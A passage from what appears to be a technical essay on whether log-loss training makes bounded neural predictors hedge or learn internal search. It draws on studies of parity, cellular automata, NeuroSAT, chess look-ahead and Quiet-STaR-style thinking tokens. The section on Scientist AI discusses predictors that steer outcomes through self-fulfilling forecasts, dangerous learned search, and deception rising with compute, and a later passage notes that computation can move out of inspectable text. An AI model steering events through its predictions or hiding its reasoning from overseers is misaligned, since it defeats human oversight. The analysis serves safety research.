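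For a calibrated predictor under log loss, the benefit of a computation is the unused information it recovers, which is 0.80 bits in the chess example. The benefit is zero only if the result adds no information about the answer beyond what the current prediction reflects.

A decision can be much less sensitive than log loss to a change in probability. Suppose someone has to bet at even odds on whether White has a forced win in a chess position, and the predicted probability is 70 per cent. Further computation would move it to 60 or 80 per cent, with equal chances. The right bet is on White in both cases, so the computation doesn't help with this decision. It would still lower the expected log loss from 0.88 to 0.85 bits. Training with log loss can therefore reward computation that makes no difference to the person using the prediction.

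The comparison with metareasoning is imperfect because a fixed-depth network doesn't estimate the value of thinking about each question and faces no penalty for the time it takes. The standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* is a closer match. It is the best program that a given machine could run on a given mix of tasks. Such a program may do badly on a rare task if doing better would make it too much worse at others. A language model that writes out a chain of thought can vary how long it computes, so Russell and Wefald's calculation applies to it more directly, provided there is a penalty for extra steps.

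### Whether training can reach the gain

The condition f × s > g compares finished networks, but training changes a network gradually. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. A circuit that would be worth its space may never develop if its early stages don't lower the loss.

On some questions, a bounded predictor can't reduce its log loss by computing more. As far as anyone knows, the digit of pi in place 10²⁰ is one of them, so training keeps the answer near the base rate. A search with a tiny chance of success hardly changes this. If a circuit guesses at a 100-bit secret, can check its guess, and succeeds once in a billion attempts, it saves about 100 bits on that attempt, or an average of 0.0000001 bits per question. The average over all training questions is smaller still, because only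 some of them are of this kind.

For other questions, the gain is gradual. Suppose that looking one move ahead raises the chess predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, looking two moves ahead raises it to 88, and the full computation raises it to 99. If the predictor's probabilities match these accuracies, its loss falls from 0.88 to 0.72, then to 0.53, and finally to 0.08 bits. Each addition lowers the loss immediately, so training can build the search one piece at a time. Hedging is then only a temporary stage in training, as long as each piece is worth the space it takes up in the network.

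The hardest case to predict is a gain that appears only once a whole algorithm is in place. An example is predicting whether ten random binary digits contain an odd number of ones. Someone who knows nine of the digits still has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the same as if they knew none. The loss stays at 1 bit until the network uses all ten digits, then drops to zero. A network with most of the right circuit may score no better than one with none of it, so gradient descent has little signal for building the rest.

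Training may still produce the circuit. The data might include the same problem with two or three digits, which would break the single large step into smaller ones. The network might have built useful parts for other purposes, or its random starting weights might happen to contain a rough version of the circuit. The hedge could then last for most of training and disappear quite suddenly, without any change to the loss function. A steady hedge is therefore hard to interpret, because a network that has stayed at the base rate for a long time may be facing an impossible question or may be missing only one part of the circuit.

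### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that although language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote, this objective doesn't cap their ability near that of the writers. In one of his examples, a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it would have to factor the number to be sure of what comes next.

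Suppose a line of text gives the product of two 100-digit primes, followed by the two factors. For a reader who can't factor, the first factor contains roughly 320 bits of uncertainty, because there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ such primes. Nobody knows how to factor the product in a single pass through a network, so the best prediction a network can reach is a hedge, slightly improved by facts such as that a large prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Once the first factor is written, finding the second requires only division, and parts of that are easy. For example, if the product ends in 1 and the first factor ends in 3, the second must end in 7. Deeper computation within the network's reach can therefore gradually improve its prediction of the second factor, but offers almost no gain on the first.

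In replying to the claim that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the language models of the time would not factor large numbers. Prediction can also be harder than writing in more ordinary ways. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

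Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, agreed that such a model could become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he didn't think the difficulty of perfect prediction was very meaningful for a model that is nowhere near perfect. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Winning a third of the time isn't difficult, because random play achieves it. Hedging equally across the opponent's three possible moves gives a log loss of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which the player can't lower with the computation available.

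Christiano also pointed out that a model might forecast a news story directly or by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about it, and the loss function doesn't determine which. To the extent that the second method works better, the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. This matters for internal search because the candidates and the choice among them would then be at least partly in the written text, where people can read them.

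Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued that people and language models both have to divide limited computation so as to reduce prediction error. If a list of numbers is introduced as random, a capable predictor with this limit would probably use very little computation to model them. He also argued that random human slips are not worth predicting, while the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that causes it. By the same reasoning, planning might be the way to predict someone who plans that takes the least computation. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a way for a predictor to end up performing search.

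These positions are largely compatible. The list of primes shows that deeper computation can still save many bits after a model has passed human ability, but not that such questions are frequent enough to justify a circuit or that training can build one. Kulveit compared this with people who try to predict lottery numbers. They would win a lot of money if they succeeded, but that is little evidence of what they can do.

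### What Scientist AI's objective rewards

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that extra computation is a safety advantage for their proposed system, Scientist AI, because it brings the system's outputs closer to the correct probabilities and, with some caveats, makes them converge in the limit. They propose training losses that reach zero only when the network gives exactly the right conditional probability. Because the training examples can be synthetic, a larger network can keep improving after an imitator would have run out of human data. They contrast this with ordinary language models, where they see deceptive behaviour increase with compute.

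Work on amortised inference supports the claim about the optimum. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) explains that the exact posterior is the only minimiser of the expected loss if the score is strictly proper, as log loss is. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) includes the necessary condition that the network be expressive enough. A bounded predictor is one that fails this condition on some questions. On those questions, it can do no better than the best hedge its architecture allows, but a larger network may do better.

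Convergence therefore requires that a hedge always incur a loss when the posterior is sharper. In the newer version of the design, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other Predictor. A probability of 50 per cent for a fair coin incurs no loss, because the posterior is also 50 per cent. But the posterior for a fully specified Go position is 0 or 1, and so is the answer to whether the posterior probability of some harm exceeds 0.9. Any hedge on those questions leaves a positive loss. If looking ahead is the way to reduce that loss with the least computation, the objective rewards it.

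The designers also control how often each kind of question appears. Bengio and colleagues require training to give non-negligible weight to safety questions, which ask how releasing a prediction would change the probability of harm. If questions that call for look-ahead make up 1 per cent of training, saving 0.8 bits on each lowers the average loss by 0.008 bits per prediction, a thousand times as much as if they made up one question in 100,000. Look-ahead seems likely to help in forecasting the effects of an action, so log loss may reward search most on the questions that matter most for safety.

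Limited computation can also favor theories that are easier to compute. The Scientist AI estimates how probable the data are under each theory, and it may underestimate this for a theory whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. Suppose two theories have equal priors, and the data have probability 0.9 under the exact one and 0.3 under a rough one. The exact theory should be three times as probable as the rough one. If the network can find only 0.05 of the 0.9, it will instead judge the rough theory to be six times as probable as the exact one. Bengio and colleagues use this effect to explain why the system would rely on chemical approximations for large molecules instead of quantum physics. A shortage of computation can therefore make the network favor the less probable theory instead of hedging, though the effect shrinks as computation grows.

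The design still generates and evaluates candidates. In the 2026 version, a second trained network, called the Explainer, proposes statements that might help with a question, such as a sketch of a proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system can average its answers over several sets of statements. Bengio and colleagues thus put part of the extra computation into sentences that people can inspect. But the Predictor still evaluates those sentences using its own weights, and training still rewards any circuit that makes the evaluations more accurate.

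### Removing inconsistencies

Bengio and colleagues describe a training process that works by removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities. Amortised inference already has losses of this kind. For data x and any possible explanation θ, Bayes' rule implies that

P(θ) P(x | θ) / P(θ | x) = P(x).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on θ. If a network's estimate of P(θ | x) makes the left-hand side vary between explanations, the estimate must be wrong, and a loss can penalise this variation even when the true explanation is unknown. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that such self-consistency losses can use real data, whereas standard training depends on simulations.

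This suggests that consistency training can penalise a hedge that log loss alone would leave in place. That is an inference from the form of these losses, not a result from the literature. Log loss acts only on questions with recorded answers. Suppose a predictor gives White a 70 per cent chance of having a forced win in an unlabelled chess position, but one of White's legal moves leads to a position where the predictor is 99 per cent sure that White can force a win. The two answers conflict, because White could play that move. If the penalty is the KL divergence between the two probabilities, it is 0.45 bits. If 99 per cent of such positions were wins, answering 70 per cent instead of 99 would increase the average log loss by the same amount.

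The network can remove the conflict without making its good answer worse only by considering the next move when it judges the current position, which amounts to one step of look-ahead. Repeating this along a line of play could teach it further steps, each with its own small gain. Consistency training might therefore let the network improve gradually where it would otherwise have to learn a whole algorithm before gaining anything. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used a related method in the early 1990s, learning from the differences between its successive estimates during a game as well as from the final result.

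A network can also become consistent by being vaguer. It could lower the 99 per cent to 70, although log loss would penalize this wherever the easier position has a recorded answer. For one-way functions, no fast predictor can be both consistent and accurate in the easy direction. With 100-bit strings and equal numbers of questions in each direction, hedging on the easy questions as well would add 100 bits of log loss and remove 100 bits of inconsistency. If training gives a bit of inconsistency more weight than a bit of log loss, the network does better by hedging on questions it could have answered. Consistency training can therefore encourage search where search is feasible, but it can also encourage needless hedging where it isn't.

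### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues base their case for safety on a training process that never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers, rather than on an absence of computation inside the Predictor. They call this property consequence-invariance. Training can include asking the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers and penalising forecasts that differ from the posterior. But it must not favour one Predictor over another because its answers would lead to a preferred outcome, whether real, predicted or desired.

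In practice, this means training on a fixed dataset. If people later observe what followed from a prediction, they can add the observation to the data for a future training run, but it can't affect the current one. The rule also applies to choosing among saved versions of a network, because picking the version whose predictions came out best after release would favour any version that made its own predictions come true.

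The formal definition uses rearrangements of the future. Take any transformation σ that relabels possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every question for which both sides are defined. The exact posterior has this property, but so does a predictor that always answers 50 per cent, so invariance is no guarantee of accuracy. A half-trained network will almost certainly lack it, because its errors are not symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it only of the training process, which must treat Q and its relabelled version alike.

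Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The probability of a step to the right equals whatever the system predicts, as long as the prediction is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every prediction in that range comes true, so the system could use its forecasts to steer the marker. Left and right are symmetrical, so an invariant Predictor that favours moving right at 3 must favour moving left just as strongly at −3. It can't guide the marker to 5 from every starting point, because it would have to favour moving right at both positions. It could still guide the marker to 0, since that pattern is symmetrical. They acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many symmetries the system's questions can express. They also acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is a strong requirement and hard to verify from behaviour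 alone.

None of this prevents training from rewarding a search for accurate answers. What it removes is a direct reward for searching for answers with useful effects. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to intractable posteriors, where they say that limited computation may call for caution but doesn't create a reward for steering the world. The remaining danger is that a search with the wrong criterion might arise by accident. They limit its probability with a bound:

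probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share at a given level. The argument depends mostly on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1 per cent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only to illustrate the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

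Log loss could raise C by favouring search. Suppose that only networks with a learned search can be dangerous, and that, at some level of loss, one network in a million has such a search before training and half do afterwards. If training is otherwise neutral, the dangerous share rises 500,000-fold. That increase would hardly matter if dangerous Predictors were really as rare as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a search that ranked answers by a harmful criterion might produce all 10,000 errors from a single cause, and multiplying 10,000 separate probabilities would then badly underestimate the risk. The argument depends on how often a search trained for accuracy uses some other criterion away from the training data.

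Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different starting weights, group them by loss, and look for dangerous ones within each group. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that turned up none would not be enough to establish it.

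## What do trained networks do when a question exceeds their computation?

A trained network may keep hedging because it has too few layers to compute the answer, because it has not yet learned the computation, or because using its limited capacity for other computations reduces the loss more. To find the reason, researchers have to change the number of layers, the length of training or the size of the network, and check whether the loss falls. Artificial tasks suit these tests well because the lowest possible loss is usually easy to calculate.

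### Cellular automata

Rule 30 is one of 256 rules for simple cellular automata, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and changes according to its own state and its neighbours'. Finzi and colleagues trained language models with one to nine layers to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps under Rule 30. Nothing in the task is random, so a predictor with enough computation would have zero loss.

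Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. Over 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the final row is the starting row shifted 48 places to the right. The models quickly learned to predict the final row, although they all had far fewer than 48 layers.

Rule 30 is almost as simple to state. Each cell copies its left-hand neighbour, then flips the result if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour was a 1. But after 48 steps a cell can depend on the whole starting row, and nobody knows a general shortcut for computing it. The loss did not fall during training. The time-bounded entropy stayed at its maximum, equivalent to hedging at 50 per cent on every cell, with a loss of about 64 bits per row.

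Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. For this rule, the loss kept falling slowly as Finzi and colleagues used more compute. A model that has learned how fast gliders move can predict part of the final row and give hedged probabilities for the rest, and it can improve by learning more kinds of collision.

The most likely explanation for the rule 30 result is that networks of this size couldn't compute the answer. To simulate 48 steps in nine layers, a network would have to do more than five steps per layer. The result of six steps depends on 13 cells, which have 8,192 possible combinations. That isn't obviously impossible for a wide network. Every training question also used the full 48 steps, so the models had no easier version to learn from. A longer or better-designed training run might have produced better results. The transformer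 described earlier learned eight steps of rule 30 forwards, though not in reverse.

Finzi and colleagues also tried a partial version of the reverse problem. They applied four steps of rule 30 to a row of 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells, and trained three-layer models to predict the final row one cell at a time. With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, so the lowest possible loss is about h bits. The models reached this loss in every case, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h.

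This is what one would expect from a network that runs every candidate through the rule and drops those that conflict with the final cells it has already seen. With five hidden cells, it would have to track 32 candidates. That would be an internal search, which a three-layer network learned from log loss alone. The evidence is indirect, because Finzi and colleagues inferred the strategy from the losses and the compute, and a network with enough shortcuts might produce similar curves. Either way, early in training the models hedged on cells that they later learned to predict, so those hedges reflected incomplete training.

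More computation can also change which solution is best. Finzi and colleagues trained some models to predict the result of 64 steps of the cellular automaton rule 54 directly, and others, which they call "looped", to write out intermediate rows first. With little compute, the direct models had the lower total of program length and loss, probably because they learned more and more about gliders. Above a certain amount of compute, models that wrote out a row every four steps suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to simulate the automaton, which takes a much shorter program. Writing out a row every 8, 16 or 32 steps gave no advantage.

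Below the threshold, step-by-step simulation was not worth the computation it required, so this experiment comes closest to the third explanation. The looped models were also trained on the correct intermediate rows, so unlike models trained only on answers, they didn't have to learn that simulating the steps would help.

A lasting hedge can be quite detailed. In the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, small errors in the starting point grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a model to predict the state so far ahead that an error would grow by a factor of about 10¹³. Knowing the starting point barely improved the model's loss, but the model learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time and spread its probability over that region instead of over all possible states. The model received the starting point to only 10 bits of precision, so its hedge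 may partly reflect missing evidence rather than limited computation.

### Hedges that end suddenly

In parity tasks, a hedge can last for most of training and then disappear. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave small networks strings of n random bits. The right answer depended on whether an odd number of k particular bits were ones, and the networks had to learn which bits mattered. If 4 bits out of 30 matter, there are 27,405 possible sets. As in the earlier example with ten digits, finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer.

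A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the set of relevant bits, but training took far longer. Barak and colleagues tested 15 network designs on strings of up to 30 bits with up to four relevant ones. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. For most designs, the error hardly moved for a long time and then fell sharply. The exceptions were two designs with polynomial activation functions, whose errors declined steadily from the start.

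According to Barak and colleagues' analysis, the network makes progress throughout the plateau, although the loss doesn't reflect it until the end. Each update strengthens the weights on the relevant bits slightly more than the others. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the networks tried random settings until one worked. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even when they received different data.

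*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports similar hidden progress in a one-layer transformer. The network received 16 numbers and had to output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. It quickly learned to copy the first number, but the loss then stayed high. During this plateau, its attention, which determines which earlier symbols it uses, was already shifting towards the right pairs.

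Researchers tested whether attention was the bottleneck by intervening in training. Multiplying the attention on the right pairs by 10 made the network learn sooner, and weakening it prolonged the plateau. When they fixed the attention at its final values and retrained the later layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Giving the network the final version of its other main component, the multilayer perceptron, didn't help. The network had enough layers to solve the task from the start, so the plateau came from a part it had not yet learned.

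During the plateau, the network's most probable output was often the same number repeated. A user who saw only this output might think the network was confidently wrong, and would need to see the probabilities to tell whether it was hedging. Gopalani and Hu also found repetitive outputs early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo, which suggests the effect is not limited to toy tasks.

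How long such a hedge lasts depends on the details of training:

- *Objective.* In *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a transformer had to find the 6 relevant bits out of 20. With standard training, it reached perfect accuracy only after a much longer plateau than with masked diffusion, which hides random parts of a sequence and trains the network to fill them in.
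- *Data.* *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that more varied data slowed transformers down on parity tasks. With a fixed number of training steps, a smaller data set could therefore give better results.
- *Chance.* *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the step at which an ability appears varies randomly, both between starting weights and over the course of training. One network may still be hedging when another of the same size has learned the answer.

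On other tasks, training passes through a series of plateaus, each with a better hedge than the last. Finzi and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol set the probabilities for the next. The network received only part of the table of these probabilities and had to infer the rest from the sequence. At first it used the table where it could and otherwise relied on how common each symbol was overall. Later it learned to count what had followed the same symbol earlier in the sequence, and its loss reached the value calculated for that method.

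*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) describes a case where the plateaus closely match calculated losses. The networks had to predict the last symbol of sentences from an artificial grammar with eight symbols and three levels of rules. Each rule expands a symbol into two or three others, and a sentence doesn't show where one group ends and the next begins. The best possible predictor uses the inside-outside algorithm, which builds every grouping that looks possible locally, then uses the rest of the sentence to rule out those that don't fit.

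Assigning equal probability to eight symbols gives a loss of 3 bits. The network's loss first plateaued at about 1.75 bits, the best loss for a predictor that uses the previous two symbols but can't distinguish whether they belong to the same group as the last one. Once the network could make this distinction, its loss fell to about 1 bit. It then dropped twice more, first to the loss that the inside-outside algorithm achieves with two levels of rules, then to the loss it achieves with all three. Parley trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activations and found that each new stage began when the classifiers could identify another part of the sentence's structure.

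The experiment also separates two of the explanations for hedging: the network hasn't yet learned to compute the answer, or it can't. A six-layer network took up to about two million steps to reach the final stage, so its earlier hedges came from not having learned the computation yet. Three-layer networks never reached the lowest loss, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for about ten million steps, so they probably couldn't compute the answer. Parley conjectures that the task needs at least four layers but doesn't prove it. Going from six layers to twelve made almost no difference. When every training sentence had the same grouping, so that the network had no alternatives to rule out, three layers were enough.

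The six-layer network comes close to searching internally, since the inside-outside algorithm generates candidate groupings and discards the ones that fail. Parley found the most abstract part of the sentence structure in the middle layers, while the later layers gradually refined the prediction. The test sentences used only three-way rules, which is true of only about one in 8,000 training sentences. The network must therefore have learned a fairly general procedure instead of memorising common sentence shapes.

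### NeuroSAT: a hedge until the search succeeds

A network that can repeat its computation may need to hedge only while it is still computing. A well-known example is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained on satisfiability problems (*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, 2018). The task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not-x or y)" is satisfiable because it is true whenever y is true. A formula with 40 variables has about a trillion possible assignments, and no known method is fast on all satisfiability problems.

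NeuroSAT stores a list of numbers for each variable, each negated variable and each clause of the formula. In each iteration, the clauses receive messages from the variables they contain and then send messages back. The network uses the same weights in every iteration. After 26 iterations, each variable and each negation produces a vote, and the average vote determines the probability that the formula is satisfiable. Training used log loss on whether the formula was satisfiable, and the training data included no satisfying assignments.

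Selsam and colleagues designed their training problems to discourage hedging. The problems came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed only in whether one variable in one clause was negated. A network that relied on rough statistics, such as the number of clauses, would therefore be limited to 50 per cent accuracy. A standard recurrent network, which read the clauses in sequence, did no better than chance even on its training data.

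NeuroSAT reached 85 per cent accuracy on new problems with 40 variables. On a typical satisfiable problem, nearly all the votes were weakly for "unsatisfiable" during the first iterations. Then they switched quite suddenly to a confident "satisfiable" and stopped changing. Selsam and colleagues could then extract a satisfying assignment from the network's activations for 70 per cent of the satisfiable problems, nearly as many as the 73 per cent that the network classified correctly. This is strong evidence that the network was searching for an assignment.

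The weak "unsatisfiable" votes are a sensible hedge. NeuroSAT answered "unsatisfiable" for 96 per cent of the unsatisfiable problems and 27 per cent of the satisfiable ones, so with equal numbers of each, that answer is right 78 per cent of the time. "Satisfiable" is right about 95 per cent of the time, because the network rarely gives that answer without having found a solution. Selsam and colleagues don't report whether the probabilities matched these rates exactly, but the network is more confident in the answer that is more often right.

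When the search failed, it usually seems to have been because NeuroSAT ran for too few iterations. When it ran for longer, it could solve larger problems than any in its training data, and it kept finding solutions after hundreds or even thousands of iterations. The algorithm it had learned could find those solutions, but not within 26 iterations.

By contrast, the network never became confident about unsatisfiable problems, however long it ran. One can check a satisfying assignment quickly, but a proof that none exists may be extremely long. When Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on data where every unsatisfiable problem contained a small contradiction, it learned to detect the contradictions instead. A network therefore learns to search for evidence that is common and easy to find in training.

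NeuroSAT is better suited to search than a fixed-depth language model because it can repeat its computation, its structure mirrors the problem's, and its training data contained few useful shortcuts. But it was trained with ordinary log loss, and it learned to search even though it could hedge. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) built search into the architecture. At each step, its network proposes an assignment, receives a score for it and updates its internal state. The network outperformed an earlier neural solver on every problem type tested.

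### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. The network can also suggest a move on its own, in a single pass. It was trained on games the program played against itself to match the results of the slower search, so its training rewards it for predicting the result of a deeper computation than it can carry out.

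In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network by itself considers future moves. They chose tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play, where the right first move is hard to find without seeing what follows. In one experiment, they replaced parts of the network's internal activations and measured how much its choice of move changed. Replacing activations on the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect. The network therefore contained information about those moves, and that information influenced its answer.

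"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" doesn't call this look-ahead search, because its experiments followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. The paper also doesn't identify the algorithm behind the look-ahead, and it notes that chess may favour look-ahead more than most domains do.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that in some positions the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves. Cruz also found evidence that it considered several possible sequences of moves, which brings it closer to internal search, although the behaviour varied a lot between positions.

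A network can contain look-ahead that its final prediction doesn't follow. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors override it. A wrong or hesitant answer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the computation. This case doesn't exactly fit any of the three explanations, because the network has learned a way to find the answer with the computation it has, but its final prediction gives more weight to rules that take less computation.

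Finzi and colleagues trained some language models on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final board, and others on games written with the final board first. The second order is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game reached that board, whereas working out the board from the moves is straightforward. With enough compute, the models trained on the harder order had a higher remaining loss but also learned more structure from it.

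That extra structure helped with one later task. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two groups of models were about equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were much better at judging which side was ahead. At small compute budgets, the two orders produced no difference in loss or structure. Finzi and colleagues think that these models had learned only surface patterns common to both orders. Results for a total compute budget don't show whether the models were too small to learn more or were trained too little.

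### Scoring extra steps by what they add

Writing out intermediate steps makes parity easy to learn, because each step only combines the previous result with one new bit. But ordinary log loss doesn't necessarily make a network use those steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers to predict the parity of 50 random bits. In one setting, a quarter of the training examples gave the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the final answer.

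After 12.8 million training sequences, a network that always chose the most probable next symbol gave short answers and was right half the time. When Tsilivis and colleagues instead sampled from its probabilities, it gave long answers a quarter of the time, the same proportion as in the training data. The long answers were correct and the short ones were right half the time, so overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent. The network had learned a reliable method, but minimizing log loss meant using it only as often as it appeared in the training data.

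They found that the network switched to long answers by default once these made up more than a third of the data. One can derive this threshold directly. Let p be the share of long answers. A long answer begins by repeating the first input bit, and by chance half of the short answers begin with the same symbol. After writing that symbol, a calibrated network should continue with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

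The probability of continuing is more than one half only if p is more than one third. When p is one quarter, the probability of continuing is 40 per cent, so the most probable choice is to stop.

The network gave even odds on short answers because it had not yet learned to compute parity directly. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even a shallow transformer can represent parity, and networks trained on only 11 or 12 bits eventually learned to answer directly. With 50 bits, learning to do so would have required an unreasonable number of examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers soon raised accuracy to 100 per cent, because long answers were right more often and so were reinforced. This worked only once the network had learned the long method through ordinary training.

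Another approach keeps the log loss and uses it to score the extra steps. In Zelikman and colleagues' *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a language model writes a short hidden "thought" after each token (a word or part of a word). Training favours thoughts that improve the model's predictions of the text that follows. The method improved performance on reasoning tasks. *Quiet-STaR* also suggests that a model could learn to predict when a thought will be useful and allocate computation accordingly, which an ordinary fixed-depth network can't do.

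*RLP* (2025) states the reward explicitly. It is the gain in log-likelihood from adding a thought:

reward = log₂ P(next token | context, thought) − log₂ P(next token | context).

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a chess question a probability of 70 per cent without generating a thought and 99 per cent after generating one. The reward for the thought is 0.50 bits. If the thought instead misleads the model and lowers the probability to 1 per cent, the reward is −6.13 bits. In the earlier example of piece-counting and deep computation, the average reward for replacing the calibrated hedge with the deep computation would be 0.80 bits, equal to the reduction in log loss.

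The formula works differently when the model can't compute the answer. If the model already gives each value of a distant digit of pi a probability of 10 per cent, a thought that doesn't change these probabilities gets no reward. As long as the digits are unpredictable, a thought that does change them lowers the score on average. The reward therefore encourages extra steps where they help and gives the model no incentive to change a good hedge where they don't. This follows from the formula, but an imperfectly trained model might behave otherwise. In the paper's test, the method raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19 per cent, but these scores don't measure how the model's hedges changed.

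*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a related method that rewards a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token. The paper reports better next-token accuracy, with further gains from more training compute. But a reward that counts only correct predictions gives a model no credit for a well-calibrated probability, such as 70 per cent. Compared with RLP, this method gives a model the same incentive to reason about questions it can answer, but less incentive to report its uncertainty about the others.

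People can inspect written thoughts, but training can move the computation back inside the network. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) starts with Quiet-STaR's thoughts and trains the model in progressively harder stages. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction, without written thoughts. If the model keeps the benefit of thinking, some of the work must now take place in its weights and activations. The design therefore creates a direct incentive for more internal computation, which could be either a search or a set of faster shortcuts.

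Looped networks repeat the same layers instead of writing out text, so they can compute for longer without adding parameters. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) trained one such network, a recurrent transformer, on difficult Sudoku puzzles. In a test with five sets of starting weights, the share of training puzzles the network solved completely rose from 2.2 per cent after 2,000 passes through the data to 94.5 per cent after 40,000. On new puzzles, the share peaked at 58.5 per cent after 28,000 passes, then fell to 50.0 per cent.

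The log loss on new puzzles was lowest somewhat earlier, at 24,000 passes, and had risen by about a third by the end. For a while, the network solved more new puzzles even as its probabilities got worse. A completed Sudoku follows from its clues, so the remaining loss came from missing computation or false confidence, not chance. The later increase is typical of overfitting, in which a network becomes confident because of details that hold only in its training data. The five runs differed widely, especially at the end, but their averages show that a network with room for repeated computation can lose usefully hedged probabilities without finding the right answer.

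## Do language models hedge honestly on questions they cannot compute?

For rule 30 or a parity task, researchers can compare a network's loss with the lowest possible loss. They can't do this for most questions people ask a language model, so they usually check calibration instead, which at least shows whether the model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct.

The main studies of calibration mix questions where a model may lack knowledge, such as a person's birthday, with questions where it may lack only computation, such as a multiplication. Only the second kind bears directly on whether models hedge instead of computing.

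### When a low loss brings calibration

A miscalibrated predictor can lower its log loss by relabelling its outputs, as the bluffing chess predictor could by replacing 99 per cent with 70. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, under any strictly proper score, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss. This holds even if that loss is far above the lowest possible.

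Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only gentle relabellings, in which the correction changes no faster than the output does. Let G be the largest drop in squared error that any gentle relabelling achieves. Let E be the calibration error, defined as the largest possible average of (outcome − prediction) × weight, where the weight lies between −1 and 1 and also changes no faster than the prediction. Then

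E² ≤ G ≤ 2E.

If a predictor gives 80 per cent to every claim and 70 per cent of them are true, E is 0.1. Changing the prediction to 70 per cent lowers the mean squared error by 0.01, which is E². A similar result holds for log loss when the relabelling adjusts the log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), instead of the probability q.

A smooth adjustment to a network's predicted probabilities takes only a few extra layers or a small change to the existing weights. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training should produce it. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible reason why large networks are often calibrated, but they don't prove that training works this way.

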